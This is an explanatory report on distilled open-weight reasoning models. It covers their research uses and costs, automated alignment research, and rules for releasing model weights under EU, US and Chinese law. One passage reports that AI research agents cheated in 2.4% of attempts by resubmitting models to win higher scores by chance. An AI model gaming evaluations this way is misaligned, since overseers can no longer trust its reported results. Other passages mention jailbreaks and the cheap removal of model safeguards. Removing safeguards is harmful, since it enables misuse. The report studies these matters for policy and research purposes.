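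direction = mean activity around that behaviour − mean activity overall

Suppose a layer's activity consisted of just two numbers, which averaged (1.0, 2.0) overall and (1.5, 1.2) around backtracking. The direction would be the difference, (0.5, −0.8). Real models have thousands of numbers in each layer.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the students backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The directions for uncertainty and for testing examples worked similarly. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the internal activity and saw the behaviour change. Yong and Bach used the same kind of intervention in their study of self-jailbreaking. The test measured only how often each behaviour appeared, so it doesn't show that more backtracking gives better answers.

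### What an experiment costs

*Thought Anchors* sampled 100 continuations at each sentence of twenty 144-sentence traces, for a total of 288,000 continuations. If the average continuation is half a trace, or 2,100 tokens, that is about 600 million tokens.

If one NVIDIA H200 processor, working on many continuations at once, writes 3,000 tokens a second with a 14-billion-parameter model, the job would take about 56 hours. It would cost about $190 at $3.44 an hour, the cheapest standard rate in *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* (2026). The speed is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of two. Prices also vary, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists the older H100 at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. Even so, a student on a modest grant could afford it.

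Buying 600 million tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $12,000, and researchers would not get the full reasoning. They would get it by running R1, but R1's weights alone would fill five H200s. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 28GB at two bytes per parameter, which is a fifth of one H200's memory.

### Repairing ten faults in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents as researchers. The agents tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private data, in open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. These models weren't distilled from R1, but the study shows what researchers can do when they can retrain models cheaply and without restriction.

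Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one H200, and saw how it scored on three to five tests. The score for each test was

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean across the tests, which is zero if any score fails to improve, so they had to improve every score. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

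For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

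Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or about $260 at the H200 price above. Five agents at $4 an hour each for 48 hours add $960. The total is around $1,200 per fault, before the cost of running the tests. Chen and colleagues would pay one human researcher the same amount for eight hours.

### How much safety research uses open weights?

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, sorted 330 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by the models they used:

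| Models used | All work (%) | Highly cited work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both open and closed | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Open-weight only | 25.8 | 12.9 |
| Closed, through a service | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Closed, inside the developer | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Nine in ten papers used at least one open-weight model. Not all of them necessarily needed one, because some papers that used both open and closed models may have included the open model only for comparison.

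The same analysis judged that 2.7% of 477 contributions needed a frontier model for their main result. An AI model made these judgements, and its score matched the author's on only five of ten papers checked by hand, though none of the disagreements involved the frontier category. The analysis also can't include unpublished work inside the leading companies, where frontier models probably matter most. It is decent evidence that researchers can establish most published results on weaker models, but it doesn't show whether those results also apply to frontier models.

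### Do findings about a student hold for other models?

Venhoff's group tested whether distillation and reinforcement learning change a model in the same way. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine reasoning models with the models they started from. For each pair they built a hybrid in which the original model writes the text and the reasoning model runs alongside. Where the two disagree about the next token, the hybrid identifies the kind of step the reasoning model is taking and steers the original towards it, using a direction found in the original model. The result is

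share recovered = (hybrid − original) / (reasoning model − original)

A high share suggests that the original could already take the right steps and training mostly taught it when to use them. The fairest comparison is between three models that all began as Qwen2.5-32B and score within three points of each other on every test:

| Model | Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | Hendrycks-MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
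| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1's 32B student | Distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

Across all sizes, Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation, though the distillation figure seems to leave out one of the three tests and is about 8% with all of them included. They conclude that distillation teaches a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use the ones it has. They acknowledge that their directions may simply fit distilled models badly.

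If they are right, an explanation of how R1's student backtracks could be wrong for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone. It might still hold for many other reasoning models. Alibaba trained QwQ on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and QwQ looks much more like R1's student. DeepSeek also combined the two methods to make R1. QwQ is only one model, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the students are less unusual than the contrast with pure reinforcement learning implies.

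*ReJump* (2025) found that R1's students mostly reason more like R1 than like the models they started from, and that QwQ explores and checks its work more than the 32-billion-parameter student does. QwQ and that student may also differ a lot in training data and length of training, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

Models also differ in how they decide to refuse a request. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) examined prompts where refusal depended on the reasoning trace. In R1's Llama student, the decision usually came very early, often in the first sentence, while in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it formed gradually. The same opening sentences had broadly similar effects on another R1 student, so findings may transfer well between students of the same teacher. Reinforcement learning could explain the difference between R1's Llama student and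 gpt-oss-20b, but so could the explicit safety training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss-20b and that R1's students lacked.

A model's size seems to matter less than its training in whether it acknowledges a hint. Young tested 12 models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and they acknowledged hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart. One of the models described as open-weight, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, has an undisclosed size, which makes that description doubtful.

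Chen and colleagues' training methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used, but those models are far smaller than the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing safety training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for automated research on frontier models, but Sonnet designed the training data on Opus itself, so the trial doesn't test whether a repair found on a small model would work on a larger one.

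A sensible researcher would therefore treat a result from one model distilled from R1 as a hypothesis, and repeat the experiment on an open-weight model trained with reinforcement learning. Both experiments are inexpensive. Checking the result on a closed frontier model requires the developer's help.

### Could vetted access do the same job?

Developers could let approved outsiders study closed models without publishing the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

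| Level | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the output, sometimes with the reasoning |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as token probabilities or some internal activity |
| White-box | Examine all the internals and fine-tune the model |

A developer can offer outside researchers white-box tools through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of the model. In principle, this would let them run most of the experiments described above on frontier models, where they most need to check their findings.

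Current practice falls well short of that. Outside evaluators usually get black-box access for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers worry about leaked secrets and demands on their staff. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, activity logs and temporary accounts can probably manage these risks, as they do in other industries. But their proposal covers tests for dangerous abilities, and a developer may be less willing to support years of open-ended research.

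Vetting would also exclude many people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a known safety organisation or funder behind only 150 of 954 safety papers in 2026. A scheme built around established safety groups could easily miss most of the other authors. The developer would also decide which experiments to permit and how long an old model stays available, which matters for anyone who wants to repeat a result or publish an unwelcome one.

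However, a developer can withdraw access from someone who abuses it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) that open weights allow more open research but spread irreversibly. The research argument for open release is therefore strongest for small models, which add little to what attackers already have and which almost any group can afford to study. It is weaker for a new frontier model, since few outside groups could afford to run one and vetted access could give them much of the same benefit.

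## Which rules and release practices could slow or steer the spread?

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model's weights, because no later rule can recall the copies. A short delay gives defenders some extra time, and sharing the weights only with chosen partners keeps the model from the public unless one of them leaks it. Laws based on training compute mostly don't cover distilled models. Export controls may slow the training of new open models, but no country can stop an ability from spreading while developers elsewhere release models that have it.

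### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier Chinese developer that had publicly cited safety as its reason for such a delay. In the meantime, customers could use the model through Z.ai's paid service, but only approved security partners could use its sensitive exploit-building features. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the weights on 28 August, but *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, dates the files to 25 August.

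By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of *GLM-5.3*. A few days later, Z.ai's model card showed 410,074, along with 37 compressed versions. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once others had copies.

The only lasting benefit of delaying a model's public release is what defenders fix before then. In the earlier example, a hospital finished installing an update a month after attackers got the open model. An extra two weeks would halve that exposure if someone was already working on the fix. Z.ai helped defenders by publishing, at launch, a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But two weeks is a short time for volunteer maintainers to repair so many flaws, and Z.ai had set the length of the delay in advance. Waiting until the most serious flaws had fixes would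 have given more protection.

Z.ai also added a licence condition that requires any company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to GLM-5.3. This covers the largest cloud companies, which are also the best able to screen their customers, but it does not stop a criminal from running the model on rented processors.

The smaller *GLM-5.3-Flash* has a plain MIT licence with no such condition, and by 2 September people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the full model. It scored 36.0% on ExploitBench in Cognition's tests, while the much larger Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's tests. The two companies may have used different settings, but the smaller model clearly has considerable hacking ability.

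### Sharing weights with selected partners

Cognition chose a longer-lasting restriction for SWE-2 Flash and is withholding the weights from the public. It had trained the model on cybersecurity work to help defenders, which raised the model's ExploitBench score from 11.3% to 34.8%, but attackers could use the same skills. Cognition is building a programme to share the weights with trusted companies and research labs.

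This alone probably protects people very little, because an attacker can download GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored slightly higher than SWE-2 Flash in Cognition's own comparison. SWE-2 Flash would be somewhat cheaper to run, since it uses 12 billion parameters per token, while GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion.

The better argument for Cognition's approach is that it can publish the weights later but could never withdraw them. Meanwhile, approved researchers and businesses would still get the benefits of having the weights. Each partner adds some risk of a leak, however. If each of 30 partners had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be

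1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

The numbers are invented, but they show why a programme like this has to either stay small or let partners work on the weights without receiving a copy.

### Why compute thresholds miss distilled models

Some laws use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to decide which models need extra precautions. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. This measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

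Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability, because the student benefits from training that somebody else paid for. The AI Act's recitals count pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning towards a model's total, but not the training of a teacher. Take DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Alibaba trained its starting model on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the usual six operations per parameter per token give these rough figures:

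| Work | Operations | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the Qwen starting model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing the 800,000 samples | 3 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the student | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| Training R1, including its base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No |

The student's and teacher's training compute totals are each about a third of the EU threshold, so neither model falls under the Act's presumption of systemic risk. If training the teacher had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold, the presumption would apply to the teacher, but the student's total would hardly change and would still be well below the threshold.

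New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if distillation cost more than $5 million. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning DeepSeek's distilled model cost about $3,400. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover a large share of academic work.

A compute threshold can also miss a model that is better at exploiting software vulnerabilities than one it covers. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens. That is slightly more tokens than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, so Kimi K3 is very probably over the threshold. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would need about 42 trillion tokens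 to reach it. GLM-5.3 may well fall below the threshold unless its reinforcement learning used a very large amount of compute, yet it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32.2%.

Compute thresholds can now miss closed models too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's threshold would therefore miss most of them, though many could still be above the EU's.

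Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Regulators could instead test directly for dangerous abilities. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, such as its benchmark results or number of users. But designating an open-weight model after its release is too late to prevent copies.

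### The EU's exemptions and its treatment of modified models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, but they still need the copyright policy and the training data summary.

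The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A separate exemption covers finished AI systems released under open-source licences, unless they fall under the Act's bans, its high-risk category or its transparency rules, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes.

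The Commission's July 2025 guidelines interpret "free and open-source" strictly, excluding licences that restrict use once a company passes a certain size. GLM-5.3 would therefore probably not qualify, because of its $10 billion condition, while GLM-5.3-Flash probably would. Z.ai would thus lose an exemption for GLM-5.3 because it attempted a safeguard, although a weak one.

A business that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's responsibilities for it only if the change is large. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter student took less than 0.1% of the original compute. Cognition's additional training of SWE-2 Flash could come much closer to the threshold. A mid-training stage of three trillion tokens would exceed it by itself if Thinking Machines had trained the original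 model, Inkling-Small, on fewer than nine trillion.

This rule sensibly spares a small company that adapts a model to its own code. But it is a poor guide to risk, because a change that uses little computing can still make a model much more dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. That is far less than a third of the computing used to train the model.

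The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model. Developers of models that were already on the market by August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Fines give a company with European customers good reason to test a model before publishing it. A withdrawal order can close a paid service or a download page, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

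### American rules and the limits of controlling a company

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor their risks and act if those risks grew. The Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built are the kind of result that this monitoring was meant to find. But the evidence of added harm is still poor, so the same reasoning could reasonably support either restrictions or continued monitoring today.

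Current federal policy relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary framework for developers to work with agencies on national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The Next Web writes that the framework covers certain closed models but "reportedly" no open ones so far. The gap is awkward because a review before release matters most when the developer can't correct its mistakes afterwards. In August, Axios reported that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models too.

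The government can restrict a model much more tightly while its company still controls it. Also in June, according to Mills, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways round their safeguards. American export rules generally don't cover published technology, so they offer no similar control over downloaded weights. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, but that power wouldn't extend to downloaded weights either.

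### The bill on unauthorised distillation

Congress has also looked at how open developers obtain their training data. H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was introduced on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

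The bill as introduced would work in this order:

1. Within 180 days, the Secretary of State identifies foreign entities that have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, or that sell fraudulent accounts for the purpose.
2. The State Department publishes a list of recent attackers.
3. A committee of agencies votes on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them.
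4. The President may freeze offenders' American assets and block their transactions.

The compulsory vote in step 3 covers only attacks that agencies identify after the first assessment. Campaigns such as those Anthropic reported in February could still lead to sanctions under step 4, but the bill wouldn't require any.

The main dispute is over how the bill defines an attack. The definition covers fraudulent accounts and evasion of access controls, but also training on a model's output when its terms forbid it. A French start-up that paid under its own name and then trained a small model on the answers could therefore count as an attacker. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports criticism that private contracts vary and change often, which makes them a poor basis for federal sanctions. The critics want the bill to treat conduct as an attack only if it involves both deliberate account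 fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protection for open-source development and safety research.

Much like Lambert, Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, and adds that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable. This seems the better rule because it covers the conduct that Anthropic and OpenAI described without letting a company decide through its terms of service who faces sanctions.

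FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, is partly right to argue that distillation lets China get round controls on AI chips by copying American models instead of training its own. But by the earlier estimate, stopping all unauthorised distillation would lengthen Chinese developers' lag by six months at most. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and entities and to cost $35 million by 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

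A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

### Sanctions, chips and government purchasing

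On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Z.ai is a useful test of such measures because it was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3. The listing may have made training slower or more expensive, but it did not stop Z.ai from producing a very capable model and giving it away. Sanctions could still hurt a company that wants to sell its services abroad.

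Chip controls affect the most expensive stage, training a new teacher. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House Select Committee on China welcomes a rule of 16 November that blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. If well enforced, the rule could delay the next generation of Chinese open models, but it would have little effect on small teams that distill existing ones. A project like SERA needs only about 40 GPU-days, which a team in any country without chip restrictions can rent.

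The government can also decide what its own agencies use. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) reports that in October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Such bans are hard to apply to derivative models. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

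The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This could steer businesses towards models from developers they trust, but it would not reduce the total supply of open models and might well increase it.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese law could have a larger effect on open releases than American law, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) explains how the draft would treat different kinds of access:

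| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Deploying a restricted model overseas | Controlled |
| Foreign use through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Open-source exports | Simplified licensing |

The exemption would cover existing models such as R1 and GLM-5.3. But requiring a licence for new releases of restricted technology would let the government object before publication, while an objection can still be effective. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

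It is uncertain how strictly China would use this power. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that China's State Council has ordered that an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" be built. The committee also writes that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A government that wants other countries to depend on its models has little reason to block most releases, but it might hold back a few with unusual military or hacking value.

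Even a complete stop to Chinese open-weight releases would have a limited effect at first. Everyone could keep the Chinese models they already had, and in early December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. As long as American companies kept publishing, new abilities would reach the public a few months later than they otherwise would.

### Open by default, tested first, or limited above a threshold

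Supporters of open release by default stress competition and the benefits to users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. The investor Bill Gurley argues that treating open models as a danger that requires licensing goes against free-market principles. The case for open release is stronger for any model that adds little to what people can already download, including from abroad. For example, attackers would gain almost nothing if Cognition published SWE-2 Flash now.

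The same argument is much weaker for the first open model at a new level. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored more than 20 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so its release did change what anyone could download. Three days after the launch, Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

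A middle option is to test a model before releasing its weights. This can work across borders, as it did when British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. Testing takes a developer a few weeks and gives defenders a more accurate warning. The results affect the release only if the developer has agreed beforehand to stop or change it if they are bad. The testers would also have to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, or they would underestimate what it can do.

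Others, including SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, want firm limits above some level of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. For open weights, the difficulty is that one developer can undo everyone else's restraint:

date the public gets an ability = earliest release by any developer that has it

Withholding a model delays the spread of an ability only until another developer releases a model that has it. Suppose four developers could release a model with some dangerous ability in months 5, 6, 8 and 12. If only the first holds back, the public gets the ability one month later. If the first two hold back, the delay is three months, and if the first three do, it is seven. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were tied on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, so restraint by either company alone would have achieved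 little in most areas. GLM-5.3 was well ahead in hacking, so Z.ai alone could have delayed the spread of that ability substantially.

A limit is therefore most useful for the few abilities in which one or two developers lead and a few more months would let defenders fix a lot. It should depend on tests of the model, because a training-compute threshold would miss distilled models that take little compute to train. The tests should compare the model with what is already public. China's proposed licensing and the American voluntary framework could each include such a limit without a treaty. But the American framework would first have to cover open models, and each government would need reason to believe that the other was applying the limit too.
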